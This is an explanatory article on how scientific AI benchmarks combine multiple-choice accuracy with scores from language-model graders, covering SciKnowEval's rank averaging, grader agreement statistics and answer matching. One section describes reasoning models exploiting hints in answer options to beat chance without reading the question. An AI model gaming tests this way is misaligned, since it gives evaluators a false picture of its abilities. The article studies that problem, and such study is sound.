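# Combining multiple-choice accuracy and language-model-graded answers in one scientific evaluation

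## What are the two kinds of score, and how is each produced?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many scientific benchmarks, which cover chemistry, biology, materials science and neighbouring fields, contain two kinds of task. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from several options, and a short script checks its choice against an answer key. In an open generation task, the model answers in its own words or symbols. A simple script can't distinguish a good laboratory procedure from a bad one, so a second language model, called the grader, often marks these answers. Much of the literature calls this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM is short for large language model.

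Evaluations often report the two kinds of score in one ranking table. *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 models across both. An accuracy of 70% and an average grade of 3.5 out of 5 can appear in adjacent columns of its table, though very different procedures produced them.

### One subject, two tasks

A hydrogel, such as a soft contact lens, is a soft solid in which a network of long molecules holds a large amount of water. One simple hydrogel uses alginate, a material from seaweed whose chains link up when calcium ions reach them. Delivering the calcium evenly is difficult. Calcium chloride dissolves at once, so the gel starts to set wherever the calcium solution first meets the alginate. Calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, barely dissolves until something acidifies the water. Glucono-delta-lactone (GDL) slowly turns into an acid in water, so it releases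 the calcium gradually and throughout the mixture. Researchers prefer this method to calcium chloride because the gel forms more evenly, according to *Printable homocomposite hydrogels with synergistically reinforced molecular-colloidal networks*.

As a four-option question, that piece of knowledge might look like this:

> A chemist wants a calcium alginate gel with an even texture throughout. What should the chemist add to the alginate solution?
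>
> A) Calcium chloride solution
> B) Calcium carbonate powder and GDL
> C) Calcium carbonate powder alone
> D) Sodium chloride solution

The key is B. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers that should tempt someone who half knows the subject.

An open generation task on the same subject asks the model to write a step-by-step procedure for making evenly set alginate gels from sodium alginate, calcium carbonate powder, GDL and water. Graders often receive a correct answer for comparison, called a reference answer, which can come from a published methods section such as the one in *Mechanical Properties of Ca-Saturated Hydrogels with Functionalized Alginate*. Its steps are to dissolve the alginate, stir in the carbonate, draw out the air under vacuum, add the GDL, stir for a few seconds, pour the mixture into small wells and leave it at room temperature for 20 hours. The final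 mixture contains 1.0% alginate, 15 millimolar carbonate and 30 millimolar GDL. *Biofabrication of Sodium Alginate Hydrogel Scaffolds for Heart Valve Tissue Engineering* gives this 2:1 molar ratio of GDL to carbonate as the way to reach a neutral pH.

Other recipes work too. *Design of Injectable Nanocomposite Hydrogels for Controlled Release of Nanoparticles* uses 2.5 units of GDL per unit of carbonate, with an hour on a roller mixer before the GDL is added. It tests for success by turning the vial upside down and checking whether anything flows.

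This variety makes open tasks hard to score. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines scoring a free response *R* as deciding whether *R* belongs to *A*, the set of all correct answers to the question. For a gel procedure, nobody could list the members of *A*. Multiple choice avoids this problem by showing the model one member of *A* among distractors and checking whether the model picks it. This changes the task from producing a correct answer to telling one apart from wrong ones.

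### Scoring the multiple-choice question

The prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction about format. Feng and colleagues use a four-option format in which the model must reply with "A", "B", "C" or "D" and give no explanation. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 330 problems from current materials research, allows brief reasoning but requires a last line consisting of "Answer:" and the letter. A script reads that line and compares the letter with the key. A match earns 1, and anything else earns 0. This includes output that the script cannot parse, even if the chemistry in it is good, so the score also measures, to a small degree, the ability to follow a format.

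Multiple-choice accuracy is the average of these zeros and ones. A model that picks the keyed option on 146 of 200 questions has an accuracy of 73%.

Some benchmarks give partial credit. In *FrontierMat*, 232 of the problems have more than one correct option, and a response that names some but not all of the correct options, and no wrong ones, earns half a point. The model GPT-6-Astra's 53.7% on this benchmark is therefore a mean score and not strictly an accuracy. It also has sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 58.4%, which is wide enough to matter when two models' scores differ by a few points.

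Human experts do their work before any model sees the questions, and once the answer key exists, scoring another model requires no expert. For *FrontierMat*, experimentalists and industry specialists reviewed every problem, checking among other things whether each distractor was a mistake a competent researcher might make. For *EAIRA*, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) brought in 140 researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States to write and check questions. Of the first 317 questions reviewed, 254 passed.

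### Scoring the open task

Here the prompt gives the model a role, a description of what the experimenter wants and perhaps a list of materials, and the model writes a procedure. For example, its gel recipe might have the steps in the right order but omit the amount of GDL and the vacuum step.

A script then pastes the request, the reference answer and the model's procedure into a second prompt and sends it to the grader. Feng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their instructions list six criteria for a procedure: relevance, logic and coherence, usefulness, retention of the information in the request, detail, and correctness. The grader must weigh all six together and return only "Rating" and a number from 1 (very poor) to 5. For the recipe above, it might return "Rating: 3". The script averages that 3 with the ratings for the other procedures.

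Those instructions don't specify how many points to deduct for a missing quantity, so the grader decides whether the recipe deserves a 3 or a 4, and the single-digit score doesn't record why. The correctness criterion also accepts only steps that appear in the reference procedure. A model that proposed the roller-mixer recipe, which does produce a gel, could lose marks for departing from the vacuum recipe.

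### Four forms of model grading

A rating on a scale, as in the example above, is the simplest form of model grading to set up. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called it single answer grading in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of the practice. They warned that it can miss subtle differences between answers and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the grader changes. Experts have to describe what a good answer looks like and grade a sample themselves to check whether the answers given a 4 deserve it.

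In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie, so no one has to define what each score on a scale means. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and 26 models make 325 pairs for every task. The result is also purely relative, so the better of two gel recipes may still fail to set. Experts are needed mainly to judge some of the same pairs as a check on the grader. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes for this purpose.

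Answer matching requires less judgement. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the free response, and checks only whether the response means the same as the reference. Chandak and colleagues distinguish this from grading without a reference, where the grader must in effect solve the problem itself. Matching is usually easier, though they give a counterexample. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is simple, but deciding whether two drawings show the same network can be very hard. Experts must supply a correct reference and a question narrow enough to have essentially one answer, such as "Which compound releases the calcium slowly in this mixture?" rather than "Write a procedure".

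A rubric splits the judgement into a list of criteria, each worth points. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, used rubrics for 149 tasks in which a model must adapt a published biology protocol to a new experiment. Their grader receives the task, the rubric and the response, takes each criterion separately, and awards 0, 1 or 2. Each criterion has a weight, and the final score is the weighted points earned divided by the weighted points available. A rubric for the gel recipe might work out as follows:

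| Criterion | Weight | Score (0–2) | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds GDL last | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives a workable ratio of GDL to carbonate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Disperses the carbonate before gelling starts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| States a setting time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | | 12 | 16 |

The score is 12/16, or 0.75, and readers can see which points were lost. Rubrics require the most work from experts. At least two reviewers, each with a doctorate and three or more years as a working scientist, rated every task and rubric in *BenchBench-Protocol*, and only highly rated tasks remained.

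These forms overlap in practice. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, separate the type of judgement (a score, a preference or a ranking) from the help the grader receives, such as a rubric or reference. By that description, SciKnowEval's procedure grading is a score given with a reference answer. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" alone specifies neither the type of judgement nor the help given, so readers should check a paper for both.

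### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes three ways to examine it: repeating the same test, rewording it without changing the meaning, and checking whether items that should measure the same thing give consistent results. With a language-model grader, the obvious first step is to have it grade the same answer several times.

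Validity is how far a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, so it depends on how the score is used. The gel question may be valid evidence that a model knows why chemists use GDL but poor evidence that it could write the procedure.

High reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes. A grader that awarded one point per hundred words would be perfectly reliable and of no use to a chemist. The limit in the other direction is mathematical. Random error in two measures shrinks the correlation between them, and the standard formula is

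observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If a grader's scores have a reliability of 0.64, they cannot be expected to correlate above 0.80 with any other measure, even a perfect measure of laboratory skill.

Agreement between raters is the most common evidence about graders, and raw percentages flatter it. Take an expert and a grader who each pass 90 of 100 answers:

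| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 85 | 5 |
| Expert fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds excellent. But two raters who handed out passes at random, each at a 90% rate, would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

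kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If both raters had passed half the answers, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A grader that passed every answer would agree with this expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Scott's pi, which Chandak and colleagues use, differs only in computing chance agreement from the two raters' pooled pass rate. The raters' pass rates are equal here, so pi is also 0.44.

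*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) notes that graders may rank responses similarly while one is stricter than the other. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, for example, Sivakumar and colleagues regraded 20 tasks with Claude Opus 5 in place of GPT-5.6 Terra. The two graders gave identical marks 81.2% of the time and came within one level of each other 99.95% of the time, though on a three-level scale only a 0 against a 2 differs by more than one level. All nine models scored higher with Claude Opus 5 as grader, by between 2.5 points (GLM 5.2) and 10.6 points (Claude Opus 5 itself), and the top five kept their order. Sivakumar and colleagues write that they saw no significant scoring differences between the graders, which is hard to reconcile with their confidence intervals, since all nine exclude zero.

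### Why designers use both

Multiple choice is cheap to score, and the same set of answer letters always gets the same score. It also suits automatic question writing, as *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) points out. Cappello and colleagues had a language model write 4,425 astronomy questions from 885 review articles, five per article. Grading against a rubric can take more work. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, nine models with ten attempts each at 149 tasks produce up to 13,410 responses, and the grader must consider every rubric criterion for each. The cost gap is narrower for short answers. Chandak and colleagues found that running a benchmark with answer matching cost no more than running it as multiple choice.

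Multiple-choice questions cover only part of scientific work. Scientists rarely have four options to choose from, and *K-Bench* (2026) describes a shift in biology benchmarks towards free responses in more realistic settings. Cappello and colleagues divided research into seven activities and marked which format can test each. In their scheme, both formats can test framing a research question and generating hypotheses. Only open responses can test designing an experiment to test a hypothesis, and only multiple choice can test analysing results. Neither format can test preliminary experiments, literature search or report writing, so for those they turn to studies of researchers using the models in their own work.

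## How have scientific benchmarks mixed the two so far?

SciKnowEval illustrates what mixing involves because it combines almost every available kind of score into a single ranking. Feng and colleagues have published more than one version. The figures below come from the October 2024 version, which ranks 26 models on 70,203 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The questions are grouped into 78 tasks across five levels, which are named after a passage in the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian text on learning.

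| Level | Ability | Example | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Studying extensively | Memory | Answer a question drawn from a research paper | 39,264 | 10 |
| 2. Enquiring earnestly | Comprehension | List the drug interactions mentioned in a passage | 12,896 | 25 |
| 3. Thinking profoundly | Reasoning | Predict the product of a chemical reaction | 8,368 | 22 |
| 4. Discerning clearly | Judgement about safety | Refuse to explain how to make a dangerous chemical | 5,257 | 10 |
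| 5. Practising assiduously | Application | Write a laboratory procedure | 4,418 | 11 |

Multiple-choice questions make up 75% of the total and open generation tasks 15%. The rest are true-or-false questions (7%) and relation extraction (3%), in which the model pulls structured facts out of a text.

SciKnowEval's formats are spread unevenly across its levels. The memory level is mostly multiple choice, while all 11 tasks at the application level are open generation. So when a model does well on memory and badly on application, the cause could be the harder ability, the change of format or the change of metric. SciKnowEval has no multiple-choice application tasks that would help to separate these causes.

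### Where the questions came from

Feng and colleagues built the questions in three ways, using GPT-4o for much of the writing. It turned passages from papers and textbooks into new multiple-choice questions. It reworded questions from older benchmarks, so that models were less likely to have memorised them. It also helped convert scientific databases into questions, for example by taking a molecule and its known weight from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and adding three wrong weights.

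For the laboratory tasks, the team collected published protocols from three sources. GPT-4o read each abstract and wrote a request that a scientist might make. The reagents and steps in the main text became the reference answer.

The quality checks focused on the questions drawn from the literature. GPT-4o first answered each question with the source passage available, and the team deleted any question whose answer it could not find there. Two experts, helped by five graduate students, then spent a week reviewing about 5% of the questions from each task and rejected 2.1% of them. The team used the rejected items to describe common faults, had a language model search the whole dataset for similar ones, and repeated the process until the experts were rejecting fewer than 0.2%. This is reasonable evidence that the questions and reference answers are sound, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's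 grades are, because the experts reviewed only the questions and answers.

### A different metric for each kind of task

Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions get an accuracy. Relation extraction gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's listed facts that are right) with recall (the share of the right facts that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

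If a passage mentions one drug interaction and the model lists it along with a false one, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. GPT-4o lost marks on drug interactions in a similar way, because it tended to add relations that were not in the answer key.

The open tasks have their own metrics. When a model describes a molecule or protein in words, or lists the most active genes in a type of cell, a script computes BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases the answer shares with the reference. When the model designs a molecule, the score is the average of the rate of exact matches with the reference molecule and the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features the two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either one. For a designed protein, the Smith–Waterman algorithm finds the stretch of amino acids that best matches a stretch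 of the reference protein. For the two tasks that pose harmful questions, the score is the share that the model refuses to answer.

GPT-4o, as grader, rates most of what remains from 1 to 5.

The text, molecule and protein measures need no grader, but they share a weakness with the reference-based grading described earlier, because they score each response by how closely it resembles one reference answer. A protein that did the requested job with a sequence very different from the reference would score close to zero.

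GPT-4o's own results as a contestant give an idea of how little the numbers have in common:

| Task | Metric | Score | Rank among 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology literature questions | Accuracy | 0.84 | 2 |
| Drug interaction extraction | F1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Protein description | BLEU and ROUGE | 0.12 | 2 |
| Molecule design | Exact match and Tanimoto | 0.61 | 4 |
| Protein design | Sequence alignment | 0.05 | 4 |
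| Biology procedure design | GPT-4o rating, 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 1 |

Averaging the middle column would not make sense because it mixes metrics. An F1 of 0.17 is the best result of any model on one task, while an accuracy of 0.84 is only the second best on another. Feng and colleagues say they report ranks because different metrics are hard to aggregate.

### Which tasks had a model as grader

The paper's appendix has separate grading prompts for text summaries, lists of reagents and procedures. The reagent prompt has five criteria: relevance, logic and coherence, usefulness, detail and correctness. Under both the reagent and procedure prompts, an item counts as correct only if it appears in the reference. The summary prompt is looser. It lets the grader compare the answer with the reference summary, and its criteria include fluency and conciseness.

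More tasks than these had a model as grader, to judge by the results tables. Thirteen of the 78 tasks have scores on the scale from 1 to 5. Four are summaries, one for each science. One is the derivation of physics formulas, which the paper's overview of the dataset lists as multiple choice, although no accuracy can be 4.86. The other eight are at the application level:

- procedure design in biology and in chemistry
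- reagent selection in biology and in chemistry
- three materials tasks: explaining how a material's properties suit it to a use, analysing a crystal's structure and composition, and proposing a material with a specified band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current)
- solving physics problems

At this level, GPT-4o graded all the procedure tasks and, it seems, all the materials tasks. The evidence for the materials tasks is indirect. The paper assigns GPT-4o to the generation tasks that have no other metric, and the scores are on GPT-4o's scale, but the appendix has no prompt for them. The missing prompt matters most for the band-gap task, because a calculation or a database can check whether a proposed material has a given band gap, and it is unclear what information GPT-4o had when it awarded a 2 or a 3.

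### What the ratings looked like

Feng and colleagues write in their main text that almost no model averaged 3 out of 5 on the protocol tasks, but in the appendix they write that none did. The task scores support the main text, because on biology procedures GPT-4o averaged 3.13, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.07 and GPT-4o-mini 3.01. The best averages were lower for chemistry procedures (2.96), biology reagents (2.56) and chemistry reagents (2.44).

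The team concludes that existing models cannot write high-quality protocols. That may well have been true of these models, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. The prompts describe only the two ends of the scale, so a 3 does not correspond to a pass mark or any other recognisable standard. The rule about matching the reference also lowers scores for reasons that have little to do with whether an experiment would work.

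One published example includes both a fair deduction and a doubtful one. The task was to list the materials needed to separate classes of lipids (fats and related molecules) by solid phase extraction, in which different solvents wash different molecules off a column. The reference answer has eleven entries, including a particular manufacturer's column, the same manufacturer's vacuum apparatus and solvent mixtures with exact proportions. GPT-4o's answer named several types of column and a range of suitable solvents but gave no proportions. GPT-4o also graded the answer, giving it 2 out of 5. A chemist would want the proportions, but the missing brand names should not have lowered the score, because nothing in the task pointed to that manufacturer.

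The same grader, using the same scale, gave far higher scores to summaries. GPT-4o's averages on summaries range from 4.76 to 4.88, and most of the stronger models are within a few tenths of a point of it. The 1.7-point gap between a 4.8 for a summary and a 3.1 for a procedure therefore doesn't measure how much better a model is at summarising.

Some ratings seem to reflect a failure to respond properly more than a lack of ability. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, averaged 4.59 on biology summaries and 4.54 on chemistry summaries, but 1.18 on materials and 1.02 on physics. A model that summarises chemistry texts well is unlikely to fail almost completely on physics texts. When Feng and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt, its materials average rose to 4.42 and its physics average to 4.53. Without the examples, its output was probably missing or in the wrong form. The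 main ranking uses the scores without examples, so it includes these near-minimum ratings.

### From 78 scores to one ranking

Finally, Feng and colleagues rank the 26 models from best to worst on each task and average each model's ranks, so a lower figure is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first with an average rank of 3.71, followed by GPT-4o (4.68), Qwen2-72B (6.35), GPT-4-Turbo (6.88), Gemini 1.5 Pro (7.12), Llama 3 70B (7.21) and GPT-4o-mini (8.56).

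The paper reports an average for each level and one for everything, which leaves open whether the overall figure gives equal weight to levels or to tasks. GPT-4o-mini's row settles it. Multiplying each level's average by its number of tasks recovers the sum of the ranks:

| Level | Tasks | Average rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 | 9.10 | 91 |
| Comprehension | 25 | 7.80 | 195 |
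| Reasoning | 22 | 12.14 | 267 |
| Discernment | 10 | 6.30 | 63 |
| Application | 11 | 4.73 | 52 |
| All | 78 | 8.56 | 668 |

The published figure of 8.56 equals 668 divided by 78, the number of tasks, whereas a plain average of the five levels would be 8.01. So every task counts equally, which gives comprehension and reasoning, with 47 of the 78 tasks, 60% of the weight.

Those weights follow from how many datasets the team found or built at each level, and nobody seems to have chosen them deliberately. Memory has 56% of the questions but 13% of the weight. A chemistry task with 74 procedures to write counts as much as a biology task with 14,862 multiple-choice questions, though an average of 74 ratings is much noisier. The 13 tasks scored from 1 to 5 make up one sixth of the total weight, which is coincidentally close to the 15% of questions that are open generation.

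In this case the choice between tasks and levels makes little difference at the top, since averaging the five levels equally would leave the first nine models in the same order. Ranking matters more, because it discards the distances between models. On the crystal task, all 26 averages lie between 1.00 and 1.29, but the models still receive a full set of ranks.

Average ranks also include tasks that don't measure scientific ability, such as refusing harmful chemistry questions. GPT-4o refused only 1.5% of these questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 82%. That difference would matter to a developer choosing a model for a chemistry product, but the task is only one of 78 in the overall ranking, and GPT-4o still comes second.

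### OpenAI's models under an OpenAI grader

GPT-4o-mini ranks seventh overall but third at the application level, which depends most on GPT-4o's ratings. OpenAI's models take second, third and fourth place at that level. Graders sometimes favour answers from their own family of models, so the pattern is worth investigating.

The published task scores make it possible to split the 11 application tasks into the eight on the scale from 1 to 5 and the three with mechanical metrics (molecule design, protein design and the cell task). Ranking the models on each task and averaging gives:

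| Model | Developer | Eight rated tasks | Three mechanical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | OpenAI | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 6.3 | 5.3 |

The scores are mixed evidence on whether GPT-4o favours OpenAI's models as a grader. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do better on the tasks it grades, and both of Anthropic's models do worse, which is consistent with favouritism. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gains more than GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4-Turbo gains nothing. GPT-4o-mini also finishes ahead of GPT-4o on the three materials tasks, which we wouldn't expect if GPT-4o simply preferred its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first at this level whichever way the tasks are divided.

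Three mechanically scored tasks are also a poor baseline, because designing a protein and writing a procedure are different skills, and a model can be better at one of them. Testing for favouritism would require giving the same answers to graders from other developers, or to experts, and seeing whether the order changed. The ranking is only suggestive, and because all 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, it is of little use for choosing a model now.

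### One name, several versions

A newer version of SciKnowEval appeared in October 2025, and Feng and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It has about 28,000 questions, less than half as many as the 2024 version, and covers 20 models. Its abstract repeats the general finding that models struggle with reasoning and application but doesn't describe how the scores are combined. The averages and ranks given above apply only to the 2024 version.

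Scoring also depends on which software runs the benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, maintains an open-source testing framework called Inspect. The Inspect version of Feng and colleagues' benchmark keeps the older list of tasks but uses GPT-4.1 as its default grader instead of GPT-4o. Users can choose a different grader, and the documentation gives a DeepSeek model as an example. For molecule design and the tasks with text-overlap measures, the original code returns several numbers, which the Inspect version averages.

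Someone who runs SciKnowEval through Inspect today could therefore get a procedure score of 3.4 and compare it with the paper's 3.13 without noticing that a different model did the grading. The multiple-choice accuracies would be comparable if the questions and prompts were the same. Running a single model also doesn't produce the paper's headline figure, which is an average rank that depends on the results of the other 25 models.

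### Other ways to divide the work

Some benchmarks average scores where SciKnowEval averages ranks. SGI-Bench, from the research group InternScience, has a separate metric for each family of tasks. The results table in InternScience's *SGI Bench* has five task scores for each model and a final column that equals their plain mean. The scores of two models are enough to show that the choice matters:

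| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 7.86 | 10.69 |
| Task 2 | 35.95 | 39.13 |
| Task 3 | 26.94 | 21.03 |
| Task 4 | 31.31 | 18.55 |
| Task 5 | 32.30 | 34.36 |
| Mean | 26.87 | 24.75 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wins three of the five tasks, so between these two models it would have the better average rank. GPT-4o has the better mean because it leads by almost 13 points on the fourth task and loses no task by more than 3.2 points. A plain mean reflects the size of each gap, which ranks discard, but using it assumes that a point on one metric is worth a point on another. SGI-Bench prints the five scores beside the mean, so readers who doubt that assumption can ignore the mean.

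SciEvalKit, also from InternScience, is a toolkit that runs many scientific benchmarks and reports scores by capability, combining results from benchmarks that are supposed to test the same one. This is more informative than one overall number if a user cares about, say, reasoning and not recall. But a capability's score can still mix metrics when its benchmarks use different ones.

Some of the toolkit's datasets need a language-model grader, and according to InternScience's *Quick Start* these come with a default one. Calling a grader over the internet usually requires an API key, a kind of password tied to a paid account. InternScience explains that if the user supplies no keys, the toolkit uses rule-based scoring wherever it can. Two laboratories could then score the same model on the same benchmark by different procedures, so they ought to state which one they used when they publish results.

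SDABench uses the opposite order, applying fixed checks first and sending the grader only the answers that a script can't settle. The score can still contain both kinds of verdict, and a model that formats its answers unusually may have more of them graded this way than its competitors do. Such benchmarks would be more informative if they reported how many verdicts came from each method, since grader errors matter much less when the grader judges 5% of answers than when it judges 50%.

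EAIRA, the Argonne methodology, merges results the least. Cappello and colleagues treat multiple-choice results, open responses and studies of researchers working with a model as separate classes of evidence. They don't combine these into one score, so high multiple-choice accuracy can't make up for poor open responses. EAIRA therefore doesn't produce an overall ranking, and a reader who has to pick one model must decide how much weight to give each class of evidence.

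## What does multiple-choice accuracy show, and what does it miss?

People often take a multiple-choice accuracy of 73% to mean that the model has learned roughly three quarters of the subject, or that it could answer similar questions without the options. In both cases, they assume that choosing an answer takes much the same ability as producing one.

### Choosing, checking and producing

Chandak and colleagues compare how hard it is to choose, check or produce an answer. They imagine a perfect solver for each task and work out what else that solver could do.

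Choosing the correct option from a list is easier than judging whether a single answer is right. A system that could judge any single answer perfectly could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But a system that can only choose, even perfectly, relies on a guarantee that one option is correct, so it cannot reject a wrong answer presented on its own.

Producing an answer is even harder when the question has only one correct answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check others by comparing them with it. But a person who can only check answers might have to find the correct one by trying one string of text after another until one passed.

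In the gel question from the first section, a model could reach option B by eliminating the other options, without knowing what GDL does. Sodium chloride contains no calcium, calcium chloride sets the gel at once, and the word "alone" in option C suggests that the carbonate needs another ingredient. Without the options, the model would have to think of GDL on its own.

### How much the options give away

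Chandak and colleagues measured how well a model can do using only such hints. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict the option marked correct from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training.

| Benchmark | Options-only accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 41% | 10% |
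| SuperGPQA (an expansion of the science benchmark GPQA) | 34% | 10% |

Some of the hints are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The option marked correct lists six, while the other nine options list at most three each. Another question asks for a change in entropy, and the option marked correct, "0", is the only one without a unit.

Machine-written options seem to make the problem worse. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro. Options-only accuracy reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and the options. GPT-4o wrote SciKnowEval's literature questions, so they could have the same weakness.

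Chandak and colleagues trained a model to find hints in the answer options, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. Without that training, it scored 23%. An ordinary model can also read the question and may ignore the hints, so the result doesn't show that 41 points of its score come from them. A model that is better at finding hints might score above 41%, so the figure is a lower limit on how much the options reveal.

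*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also beat chance when they see only the answer options. Longer reasoning did not significantly raise this accuracy, so it doesn't seem to uncover many more hints in the options.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to performance as long as the models did their reasoning before they saw the options. An ordinary prompt doesn't meet this condition because it shows the question and the options together. A simple remedy may be to send the question first and the options in a second message.

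### Marking the same questions in different ways

Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice with its alternatives on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They chose these problems because a rule-based program can determine whether each free answer is correct and a multiple-choice version already exists. They tested Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives each method's chance-corrected agreement with the program (Scott's pi).

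| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model sees each option separately and must accept only the right one | 0.43 |
| Large grader (DeepSeek-V3) without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small grader (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) matching answers to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching answers to a reference | 0.98 |

Giving the grader a reference answer mattered far more than the grader's size. DeepSeek-V3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the small Qwen3 model, but it graded much worse without a reference than Qwen3 did with one. For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreement came from problems where the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer.

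The 0.26 is not quite comparable with the graders' figures, though. Each grader marked the same free answer as the program, whereas the multiple-choice result came from a second attempt at the problem. A small model doesn't solve exactly the same problems every time, so two free attempts would also sometimes disagree. Measuring how often they do would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

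The separate-options method estimated the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet its pi was only 0.43. An average can look right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. These errors are tolerable in a ranking table, but not when someone is using the results to find which topics a model has failed to learn.

### Answers in words

Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues repeated the exercise on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. Two team members independently marked about 800 free answers from each benchmark against the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

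On these questions, the better graders that compared answers with a reference agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Graders without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest of these were wrong answers marked as right. Multiple-choice scoring agreed least with the human marks.

The humans had the same reference answers as the matching graders and were not specialists in every subject. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but it can't show whether the reference answers were right.

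Multiple choice inflates some models' scores more than others', which can change their ranking. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models and found that the ranking changed when the models had to answer freely. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in rank on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several of the smaller commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, perhaps because their developers had optimised them for conversation. Swapping the matching grader didn't change the ranks significantly, so one grader's preferences are unlikely to have caused these changes.

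### One scientific benchmark, three formats

MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond test what is already known. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments. Domain experts wrote its 405 tasks from papers that appeared after March 2025, too recent for the models to have trained on. The model reads a description of an experiment and predicts the outcome by choosing from three or four options, giving a number, or writing a free answer.

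An earlier version of *SciPredict* by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues includes full examples. A multiple-choice question describes two species of capuchin monkey and lists possible differences in their social tolerance and problem-solving. A free-form question describes a beam of laser-cooled atoms and asks what happens when the researchers raise the power of the laser trap. A correct answer must include both that more atoms come out and that their temperature hardly changes. A numerical question asks how far an optical device drifts over 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels is counted as correct.

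These are the results without any extra background information:

| | Multiple choice | Numerical | Free-form, fully correct | Free-form, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| Human experts | 26.5% | 8.9% | 22.1% | 36.1% |

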